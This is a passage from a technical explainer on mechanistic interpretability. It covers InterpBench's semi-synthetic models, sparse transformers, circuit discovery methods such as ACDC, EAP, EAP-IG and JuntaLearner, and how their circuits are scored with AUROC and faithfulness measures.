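The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to output a nonzero value if that value is the same on every input. Patching then replaces the value with itself and changes nothing. The loss also allows backups, because the procedure patches only one outside component at a time. If two of them carry the same information and either is enough, patching one doesn't change the model's output. To discourage this, Gupta and colleagues later changed the procedure to patch a random set of outside components at once, including each with 50% probability. They had already trained the models in their main evaluation by then.

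### What InterpBench contains and whether the circuits are there

InterpBench contains 86 semi-synthetic models trained with the strict method. Of these, 85 implement RASP programs that do small tasks such as removing repeated tokens, checking a message for spam keywords, or computing frac_prevs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, a set of RASP programs that Thurnherr and Scheurer produced with the help of language models. The transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, more than the compiled versions have, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit.

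The remaining model performs IOI and has six layers with four heads each. Its circuit is a simplified form of the one in GPT-2 small. One part detects the repeated name, a second passes this information on, and a third raises the logits of all the other names. Each part is assigned to a whole layer instead of to particular heads. The circuit has no separate parts for backup heads or for heads that lower the correct answer's logit, so methods are tested on a much simpler version of the task.

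Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed every interchange and strictness test on the validation data. They then measured how often patching each component changed the output. The rate was often 100% for components in the circuit and usually zero for those outside it. The highest rate outside the circuit for any task was 9%, in the frac_prevs model. In models trained without the strictness loss, several components outside the circuit had large effects. The separation also held when the researchers replaced activations with averages, which they had not done during training.

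InterpBench also reports a similar test on GPT-2 small with the hand-found IOI circuit, using 10,000 prompts. Patching a component in the circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Patching the first MLP layer, which the original study had not investigated, changed the output 99.9% of the time. InterpBench's own circuits are much more clearly separated from the rest of the model, at least when components are patched one at a time.

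The results are less reassuring under zero ablation. In the frac_prevs model, setting one of the outside components to zero changed the output 43% of the time. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, the median outside component changed it 75% of the time. This is partly expected, because the strictness loss allows outside components to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

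Ablating everything outside the circuit at once gave a more worrying result. When activations were replaced with their averages, the 14 models that classify tokens still gave the right answer between 63% and 100% of the time, but the frac_prevs model came within 0.05 of its original output 0% of the time. Loosening the tolerance to 0.25 raised this to 84%, but that is generous for an answer between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing so many activations together puts the model in a state it never normally enters. Whatever the reason, the correct circuit for this model would get a poor faithfulness score under mean ablation, so knowing a model's circuit doesn't guarantee that the faithfulness score will agree with it.

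### How realistic the semi-synthetic models are

Gupta and colleagues compared their semi-synthetic models with compiled transformers and with "natural" ones, which they trained on the same tasks without constraints. They first compared the distributions of weights in one MLP layer of the frac_prevs models, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The semi-synthetic model's divergence from the natural one was 0.16, and the compiled model's was 6.87. This is weak evidence that the semi-synthetic model is realistic, because two networks can have similar distributions of weights and compute different things.

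The second comparison is more relevant to benchmarking. The researchers ran Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, on all three kinds of model with a range of settings, ablated whatever it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across the settings, the accuracy of the semi-synthetic models correlated at 0.80 with that of the natural models, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models. ACDC usually did at least as well on the compiled version of a task as on the semi-synthetic one, which suggests that the semi-synthetic circuits are harder to find.

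These tests show that the models resemble small transformers trained on a single toy task, but not that they resemble a language model, which has to do thousands of things with the same components. Gupta and colleagues also found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models made no errors under patching. Several discovery methods rely on gradients, so they may perform worse on these models than on others.

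This weakens one argument for the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, since a method that can't find the circuit in such a small model will not give faithful results in a large one. That is reasonable if the small model is an easier version of the large one. But Lindner and colleagues point out that some methods might depend on properties that trained models have and compiled ones lack. Semi-synthetic models could also lack properties that a method needs, such as healthy gradients.

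Even so, the technique makes it easy to produce many models with the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. For each program, they trained 100 variants with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. They compared the models' internal activations without using the programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average match was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The models all behave alike, so a test based only on their answers could not have distinguished the two groups.

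### Sparse models that learn their own circuits

Compiled and semi-synthetic models do only what someone could write as a program. Sparse language models learn from ordinary text or code, and their training restricts how much of the network can take part in a computation, to make whatever they learn easier to understand.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that making the weights sparse is a straightforward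 way to ensure that the interactions between components are sparse.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues learned which nodes they could replace with each node's average activation while keeping the task error below a target. Their nodes are much smaller than heads and MLP layers, and include single neurons and single channels of an attention head. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predict code equally well.

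One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

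Another circuit controls whether the model closes a nested list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute this average and cause the model to close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score alone, because the researchers predicted the error from the circuit and had not used that error to find the circuit.

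These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Every zero weight rules out a connection, so the researcher knows every edge that exists, but not which edges the model uses for a given task. Gao and colleagues had to find those by pruning, which is itself a form of circuit discovery, so their circuits can't serve as independent ground truth for testing other methods. They also accept that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program has since replicated the main results and presented evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the model's true computations.

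Sparsity makes individual weights easier to explain, but most of the nonzero weights in a sparse network still have no simple description that predicts when they matter. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write candidate descriptions of single weights as small Python functions. They then switched each weight off everywhere except where its function applied, and checked on new text whether this preserved most of the weight's effect. Of the nonzero weights they sampled from the MLP layers, 15% passed in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

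*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer language model, trained on short children's stories, that limits neuron activity instead of weights. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute at any position. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight vectors, and the researcher knows which ones. Korznikov and colleagues call this structural ground truth. They also claim semantic ground truth, meaning that each neuron stands for something a person can recognise, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. The design doesn't guarantee this, so they tested it by having a language model describe 100 neurons and then use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model of equal ability and 50%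 for guessing.

Because the neurons are known, researchers can test methods that break an MLP layer into simpler features. Korznikov and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the layer's output from that same output, with a transcoder, which learns to predict the output from the layer's input. The transcoder's features were much closer to the real neurons, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder's. This result is useful for newer circuit methods, which often use such features as nodes.

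However, it doesn't show which edges belong to the circuit. Korznikov and colleagues had to use ablation to find the circuit that completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". Eleven neurons were enough to recover 95% of the probability of "eat". When they removed only those eleven, 20% of the probability remained, so other neurons must also be able to contribute to the prediction.

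### Certainty or realism

Nobody can be sure which algorithm a model has learned through ordinary training. If a researcher forces the model to use a particular algorithm, the algorithm is known, but the resulting model may be unlike an ordinary one, or the algorithm may be one that an ordinary model would never learn. Compiled models provide the most certainty about the circuit but are the least realistic. Semi-synthetic models are more realistic, but their circuits are less certain, as the ablation results for frac_prevs show. Sparse language models learn their behaviour from real text, but they have no known circuit against which to check a method's results.

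For this reason, a rising score on InterpBench is harder to interpret than a rising score on a coding benchmark. A program that passes its tests does at least part of what its users want, but a discovery method could score higher on InterpBench only because it copes well with small gradients, and be no better at explaining a language model. More realistic models would reduce this risk. Gupta and colleagues suggest training each model to implement many circuits at once, and specifying circuits at a finer level than whole heads. A method would then have to separate one circuit from others that share its components, which is closer to the problem in a language model. But someone would still have to choose those circuits without a list of the ones in real language models.

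## Running the discovery methods

Most circuit discovery methods take the same inputs: the model, pairs of original and counterfactual prompts, and a measure of the output. They differ in how they decide which edges matter. The simplest method patches each edge in turn and records the change in the output. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that this takes about n × k forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) for n prompts and k components. With 1,000 prompts and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, that is more than 32 million forward passes. This method also tests each edge only while all the others are intact, so it can miss edges that matter when two components can do the same job.

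### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole model and removes edges as long as the output barely changes. It measures the change as the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. The procedure is:

1. Choose a threshold τ and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace what the edge carries with its counterfactual value.
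3. If this raises the KL divergence by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. After the last node, return the edges that remain.

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the current circuit has a divergence of 0.050. Ablating one edge raises this to 0.054, so ACDC removes the edge, and 0.054 becomes the new baseline. Ablating the next edge raises it to 0.071, an increase of 0.017, so ACDC keeps that edge. The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but the total increase over many removals can still be large.

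The threshold largely determines the size of the circuit. In the docstring model, which has 1,377 edges, a threshold of 0.005 kept 258 edges and a threshold of 0.095 kept 34. There is no rule for choosing the right threshold, so Conmy and colleagues tried a range. The order of testing can matter too. On the induction task, they got better results when they tested the heads of a layer in increasing order, although they used decreasing order everywhere else.

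Users must also choose an ablation and an output measure. On two compiled models, ACDC recovered the known circuit perfectly at any threshold when it replaced activations with zero, but did poorly when it used activations from other prompts. The output measure affects which heads ACDC can find. If the aim is a high logit difference, ACDC removes the negative name mover heads, because the score improves without them. Trying to match the full model's logit difference instead is unstable. In one IOI run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the full model's is 3.55. An algorithm trying to match 3.55 would treat the same head as useful at one point in such a run and harmful at another. KL divergence avoids this problem, but even with it, ACDC found the negative heads only at very small thresholds.

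ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the compute it needs grows with the number of edges, which is roughly the square of the number of nodes. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B. They say ACDC can't handle models with billions of parameters or more than a few hundred prompts.

### Edge attribution patching: estimating the effect from a slope

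Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates what patching an edge would do without patching it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, built it on an idea of the researcher Neel Nanda. It relies on the gradient, which gives the change in the output per small change in each number inside the model. The score of an edge is

(z′ − z) · g

where z is the sending node's output on the original prompt, z′ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and g is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the receiving node's input. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results. If the output responded to the edge in a straight line, the score would equal the exact effect of patching.

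Real activations have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example (the numbers are invented):

1. On the original prompt, the sending node outputs (2.0, 1.0) and the logit difference is 3.6.
2. On the counterfactual prompt, the node outputs (0.5, 1.4). The difference between the two outputs is (−1.5, 0.4).
3. A backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back to the input, gives (0.6, −0.5) at the receiving node on the original prompt.
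4. The score is (−1.5 × 0.6) + (0.4 × −0.5) = −0.9 − 0.2 = −1.1.

EAP therefore predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference from 3.6 to 2.5. Running the patch might give 2.9 instead, because the slope changes as the activation changes.

The same two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the model. A node's input is a sum, so a small change to one incoming edge has the same effect as an equal change to the whole input. All the edges into a node therefore share one gradient, which an ordinary backward pass computes. For 1,000 prompts, EAP needs 2,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes, while exact patching needs 32 million forward passes.

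The user averages the scores over the prompts and decides how many edges to keep. The user also chooses whether to rank edges by the size of their effect, whatever its direction, or to rank the most helpful edges first. Mueller and colleagues rank by size when they want everything that strongly affects the behaviour, and by helpfulness when they want a circuit that performs well.

The highest-scoring edges don't always form a path from input to output. When Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits of 100 and 200 edges for subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), none of the edges EAP selected were left after they deleted nodes with no remaining inputs or no remaining outputs. A greedy search reduces this problem by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit built so far.

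EAP's estimates are rough. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared them with the exact effects and found an R² of 0.27, which means the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. They were also about twice as large as the exact effects. EAP still recovered the hand-found circuits about as well as ACDC did, so good recovery evidently doesn't require accurate estimates for every edge.

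EAP also can't use KL divergence as its output measure. It takes the gradient on the original prompt with nothing patched, where the model's divergence from itself is 0. This is the minimum, so the gradient is also 0 and every edge gets a score of 0.

### Integrated gradients: averaging the slope

The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a component is saturated, meaning that small changes to its input no longer affect its output. Suppose a component computes f(x) = min(x, 1), and an edge into it carries 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching the edge changes the output from 1 to 0, a change of −1, but EAP estimates the change as (0 − 4) × 0 = 0 because the gradient at 4 is 0.

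EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. With five steps, the example looks like this:

| Share of the way from counterfactual to original | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Slope | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average slope is 0.2, so the score is −4 × 0.2 = −0.8, close to the true effect of −1. With many more steps the average would approach 0.25 and the score would approach −1. In general the score is

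(z′ − z) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

where g₁ to gₘ are the gradients at the m steps. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice. Because most of the steps lie away from the original prompt, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence.

EAP-IG has two versions. EAP-IG-inputs blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and computes everything else from the blend. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations inside the model, one layer at a time, so the number of steps also grows with the number of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so it needs roughly 60 steps instead of 5. EAP-IG-inputs takes fewer steps, but it runs the model on vectors that didn't occur in training. A vector halfway between "John" and "Sally", for example, isn't the embedding of any word. Syed and colleagues suspected that such blends cause abnormal responses, since the worst errors they examined in EAP all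 involved edges from the embeddings.

It is not entirely clear why averaging helps. Hanna and colleagues expected it to bring EAP-IG's estimates closer to the exact effects, but it didn't do so consistently. The estimates did correlate better with the exact effects, at above 0.8 on every task, and matched them better for roughly the top 50 edges. Further down the ranking, EAP-IG had no general advantage.

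### Learned masks: training a circuit

Other methods search for the whole circuit at once. They give each edge or node a mask, a number between 0 and 1, and use it to mix the original and counterfactual activations. Running a finished circuit works the same way, except that every edge is then fully on or fully off. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

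KL divergence from the full model + λ × amount of the model kept

The first term rewards masks that preserve the behaviour, and the second rewards small circuits. After training, the user rounds the masks to 0 or 1. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit, and each new value requires another training run.

**Subnetwork probing** puts masks on nodes. The original version trained a simple classifier along with the masks to find parts of a model that hold linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier, switched the objective to KL divergence and replaced zero ablation with counterfactual activations. They tried values of λ from 0.01 to 250. Because the method selects nodes, the circuit includes every edge between two selected nodes, even edges the task doesn't need.

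**Edge Pruning**, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, puts masks on edges. A mask of 0.5 is hard to interpret because it neither keeps nor removes the edge, and rounding many such masks could change the circuit's behaviour. Edge Pruning therefore adds random noise to each mask during training, stretches the result to a range from −0.1 to 1.1, and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This makes many masks exactly 0 or 1, while gradient descent can still adjust the parameters that determine them.

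The user sets a target for the share of edges to remove, rather than a fixed λ, and this target rises during training. Runs usually remove slightly fewer edges than the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting it above 100%. They also had to add masks for whole nodes, because training with edge masks alone had trouble reaching small circuits.

Rounding also requires choosing a cut-off. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a search for one that removes close to 98% of the edges. As with EAP, the remaining edges may not form a path from input to output.

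The main drawback of Edge Pruning is how much memory it uses. In an ordinary transformer, all components read from the residual stream. With a mask on every edge, each component reads a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store every output separately. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on CodeLlama-13B by spreading the work over several GPUs, and found circuits with about 0.04% of the edges, or roughly 1,500. On GPT-2 small, they used up to 100,000 examples.

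**Uniform gradient sampling** comes from Li and Janson's work on optimal ablation. It learns a probability θ that each edge belongs to the circuit. At each training step it draws a mask for the edge at random:

- a value between 0 and 1 with probability w = θ(1 − θ)
- exactly 1 with probability θ − w/2
- exactly 0 with probability 1 − θ − w/2

If θ is 0.9, for example, the edge is fully on 85.5% of the time, fully off 5.5% of the time and in between 9% of the time. The in-between values provide the gradient for updating θ. They are most frequent when θ is near 0.5, which is when whether to include the edge is least certain. Since other edges switch on and off at the same time, each edge is tested in many different partial circuits.

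Mueller and colleagues set λ to 0.001 after trying values down to 10⁻⁷. They couldn't run the method on their larger models, even with one prompt at a time, because it needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their GPU. Researchers still use the method on small models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses it for coarse pruning before finer analysis.

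### Information flow routes: no intervention

The methods above either change activations or estimate what a change would do. Information flow routes, a method by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita, only looks at the activations from an ordinary run. It scores an edge by how much of the receiving node's input seems to come from the sender. In the version that Mueller and colleagues use, the raw score is

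max( ‖v‖ − ‖u − v‖, 0 )

where v is the receiving node's total input, u is the sender's contribution, and the bars mean adding up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the sum of the raw scores at that node makes them add up to 1.

Suppose a node's input is (3, 1), with a size of 4, and comes from three senders (again with invented numbers):

| Sender | Contribution | Distance from (3, 1) | Raw score | Final score |
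|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| B | (1.5, −0.5) | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | (−0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

This method needs neither a gradient nor a counterfactual prompt, so it takes very little compute. But a large contribution isn't necessarily an important one. Sender C might carry the only information about which name occurred twice and still score 0, while Sender A might only signal that the text is in English. Without a counterfactual, the method can't separate what matters for the task from everything else in the prompt. The scores at each node add up to 1, so comparing them across nodes means little, and users have to build the circuit by greedy search from the output.

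### When either of two components is enough

All of these methods can have trouble with redundancy. In logic, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two heads, A and B, whose outputs feed an MLP layer that computes

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. In the intact model both heads output 1, and ablation sets a head to 0:

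| A | B | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Exact patching of one edge at a time scores both heads 0 and discards them, so the resulting circuit outputs 0 instead of 1. EAP fails in the same way because the ReLU's gradient is zero when both inputs are 1.

ACDC does a little better. It tests A first and removes it because the output doesn't change. When it then tests B, the output falls from 1 to 0, so it keeps B. The resulting circuit reproduces the model's output perfectly but contains only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order of testing. A learned mask also tends to keep only one head, since the second adds to the size penalty without improving the output. In Conmy and colleagues' test, subnetwork probing also kept one head, along with several unnecessary nodes.

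EAP-IG can find both heads if the blend moves them together. At the five steps, both inputs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slope is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the other three, so it averages 0.4 and each head gets a score of −0.4. This works only if both heads change between the two prompts. EAP-IG never removes a component, so it may miss a backup that becomes active only when another component fails.

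Real models contain such backups, including the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these backups distort the scores. With ordinary patching, the name movers scored 0.14 and their backups scored 0.74, so a ranking would put the backups first. The name movers score low because, when patching disables them, the backups take over.

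### Searching for interactions: *Slaying the Hydra*

The title refers to the "Hydra effect", this kind of self-repair, named after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Testing every combination of attention heads would expose all the interactions, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use two ideas to avoid testing them all.

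One way to stop later components from compensating when an earlier one is patched is to hold them at their original values. With this restriction, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which is the expected order. This works for backups that are inactive in a normal run. It wouldn't help with the OR gate above, because holding B at its original value of 1 would keep the output at 1 whatever happened to A.

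The other idea, which does work for the OR gate, is to patch sets of heads. Whenever a set contains both A and B, the output falls by 1, and both heads can get credit. Their method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head the same starting score.
2. Draw several random sets of heads, favouring those with high scores.
3. Optionally, hold some or all of the later heads at their original values.
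4. Patch each set with counterfactual activations and measure how far the logit difference falls.
5. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make large falls more likely, then repeat.
6. As training goes on, draw smaller sets. For GPT-2 small the sizes were 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

Large sets of heads can reveal effects that no single head has, and small sets help show which heads were responsible. The final ranking uses the gradients recorded during training because the optimiser rescales each update, which hides the size of each head's effect.

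Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B with five tasks, including IOI, two-digit addition and subject–verb agreement. They measured faithfulness, how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is patched, and that second figure minus the average damage to the other tasks. Each number below is an average over the 15 combinations of model and task and over several circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits, and higher is better.

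| Method | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Removal effect minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

(MAttr, or Matryoshka Attribution, is another 2026 method. It trains by patching everything outside the circuit, whereas JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself.)

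JuntaLearner beat the gradient methods, but with one setting per model it was hardly better than exact patching of single heads, which ignores interactions. On GPT-2 small, JuntaLearner, exact patching and EAP were within a few hundredths of one another on nearly every comparison, even though this model has the best-known backup heads. The tuned version of JuntaLearner did better, but for each task and measure, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the setting that scored highest on that measure, so some of its lead probably comes from that selection.

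The experiments support patching heads in sets more than holding later heads fixed. Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved all three measures on all three models, compared with training on single heads throughout. Holding all later heads at their original values made all three measures worse on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it reduced the damage to other tasks relative to the removal effect but lowered the other two measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues can't yet explain the difference between models.

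They also ran JuntaLearner once, without tuning, on the 12 combinations of model and task in MIB. It did better than MAttr on both removal measures. Which method did better on faithfulness depended on how they summarised the results. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of 12 and MAttr 1.0 on a summary that penalises circuits for exceeding the full model's logit difference, but MAttr did better on two summaries without that penalty.

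The compute needed to train JuntaLearner doesn't depend on the number of heads, which is an advantage on large models. On Llama, the method took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching, but on the two smaller models it was two to eight times slower than exact patching. The main experiments cover only attention heads, not MLP layers, and the method ranks nodes without showing which edges connect them.

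### What each method costs and misses

Model size mostly determines which methods are practical to run. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, and could run exact edge patching only on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. They ran EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and information flow routes on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Cost | Where it is practical | What it tends to miss |
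|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | One forward pass per edge and prompt | Small models | Both of two interchangeable components |
| ACDC | About the same, with the tests in sequence | Small models and a few hundred prompts | One of two interchangeable components; heads that work against the answer |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt | Large models | Saturated components; both of two interchangeable components |
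| EAP-IG-inputs | About five times as much as EAP | Large models | Backups that are inactive on both prompts |
| Learned masks | A training run for each circuit size, and a lot of memory | Small models, or large ones with several GPUs | One of two interchangeable components |
| Information flow routes | One forward pass per prompt | Large models | Small contributions that matter to the task |
| JuntaLearner | A fixed number of training steps | Models with many heads | Edges; MLP layers in its main tests |

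A fast method can also reduce the number of edges a slower one has to test. Syed and colleagues ran EAP on the docstring task, then used ACDC to test only the edges EAP had kept. This recovered the hand-found circuit better than EAP alone, and it avoids most of the tests ACDC would run by itself. But ACDC can only remove edges, so if EAP has already discarded both inputs to an OR gate, ACDC can't restore them.

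## Scoring the circuits a method returns

Each of these methods returns either a ranking of components or a series of circuits of different sizes. When researchers have a reference or known circuit to compare against, they check how many of its edges the method found. Otherwise, they have to run the circuits and measure faithfulness.

### AUROC: ranking true edges above false ones

When the true circuit is known, the usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random ranking gets 0.5 on average.

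Suppose a model has eight edges, three in the key (T) and five outside it (F), and a method ranks them from best to worst as

T F T T F F F F

There are 3 × 5 = 15 ways to pair a true edge with a false one. The first true edge ranks above all five false edges, and the other two rank above four each, so 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 pairs are in the right order. The AUROC is 13/15, or about 0.87.

The name comes from a graph that gives the same number. The graph plots the share of true edges found against the share of false edges accepted as the cutoff moves down the ranking. In the example, the curve stays at 1/3 until the first false edge is accepted, then rises to 1 and stays there, so the area under it is 1/3 × 1/5 + 1 × 4/5 = 13/15. Because the curve covers every possible cutoff, the score can be computed without choosing a circuit size.

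ACDC doesn't rank edges, so Conmy and colleagues ran it at many thresholds and plotted one point for each circuit. They did the same for subnetwork probing with different size penalties. They joined the best points pessimistically, assuming a method gains nothing between one point and the next. A method with few useful settings therefore gets a smaller area under the curve, which can fall below 0.5.

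A method can also have a high AUROC and still return many wrong edges, because most of a model's edges are not in the circuit. The IOI key contains 1,041 edges and leaves out nearly 32,000. A method that found 90% of the edges in the key while accepting only 5% of the others would have an excellent ROC curve. But it would return about 940 correct edges and 1,600 wrong ones, so only 37% of the edges in its circuit would be correct.

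### The 2023 comparison on reference circuits

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing and with HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning), an older method that uses gradients to rank heads and other components. Subnetwork probing and HISP both select nodes, so they counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of the circuit. The table gives the AUROC over edges for the three language tasks, with counterfactual activations used for ablation. In half the rows, the methods minimized the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, and in the other half they used the task's own measure, such as the logit difference.

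| Task | Measure | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Greater-than | KL divergence | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Docstring | Task's own | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Greater-than | Task's own | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| IOI | Task's own | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

ACDC comes first on all three tasks with KL divergence, but with the task's own measure it comes last on two of them and scores below chance on greater-than. The type of ablation matters as much. When the researchers switched to zero ablation and kept KL divergence, subnetwork probing's score on greater-than fell from 0.81 to 0.16. On the two compiled models, the same switch raised ACDC's scores from 0.68 and 0.20 to a perfect 1.

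Conmy and colleagues conclude that the results are mixed on whether ACDC or subnetwork probing is better. They recommend KL divergence, partly because it recovered several of these circuits well. ACDC's lead in the first three rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used the same known circuits to help choose the setting in which it leads.

The docstring results also show that scoring against a key can be misleading. ACDC gets its highest score on the docstring task, but when the key itself is run as a circuit, it gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one on average. One ACDC run returned 34 edges that closely resembled the key's 37, and this circuit failed in the same way, with a logit difference of −1.7. A run with a lower threshold returned 258 edges and a logit difference of 0.58, slightly above the full model's 0.48. Scoring against the key counts at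 least 221 of those 258 edges as mistakes, even though only the larger of the two circuits does the task.

### The 2024 comparison on known circuits

Gupta and colleagues repeated the exercise on the 16 main models of InterpBench, which they had trained to contain known circuits. They ran ACDC, plain EAP, EAP-IG with ten steps, and two versions of subnetwork probing, one masking nodes and the other masking edges. For each pair of methods, they tested whether the AUROC scores differed significantly (p < 0.05). They also computed an effect size, the probability that a randomly chosen score from the first method is higher than one from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

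| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and the node version of subnetwork probing, which the 2023 comparison had not distinguished from ACDC. The difference between ACDC and the edge version of subnetwork probing is statistically significant but tiny, and a single p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence when there are ten pairs of methods to test. Gupta and colleagues infer that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks because they found no significant difference between the two. That inference is a little too strong, because 16 models may be too few to reveal a modest difference.

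Node-level probing selects whole nodes, which brings in unneeded edges. This probably explains some of ACDC's advantage over it. The version of probing that masks edges avoids this problem, and it did significantly better than the node version.

Plain EAP's poor result needs another explanation. Gupta and colleagues point to their models' very small gradients, which may result from the strict training. EAP and subnetwork probing depend on gradients, unlike ACDC. If this is right, EAP's low score reflects how InterpBench's models were made more than how EAP would perform on an ordinary language model.

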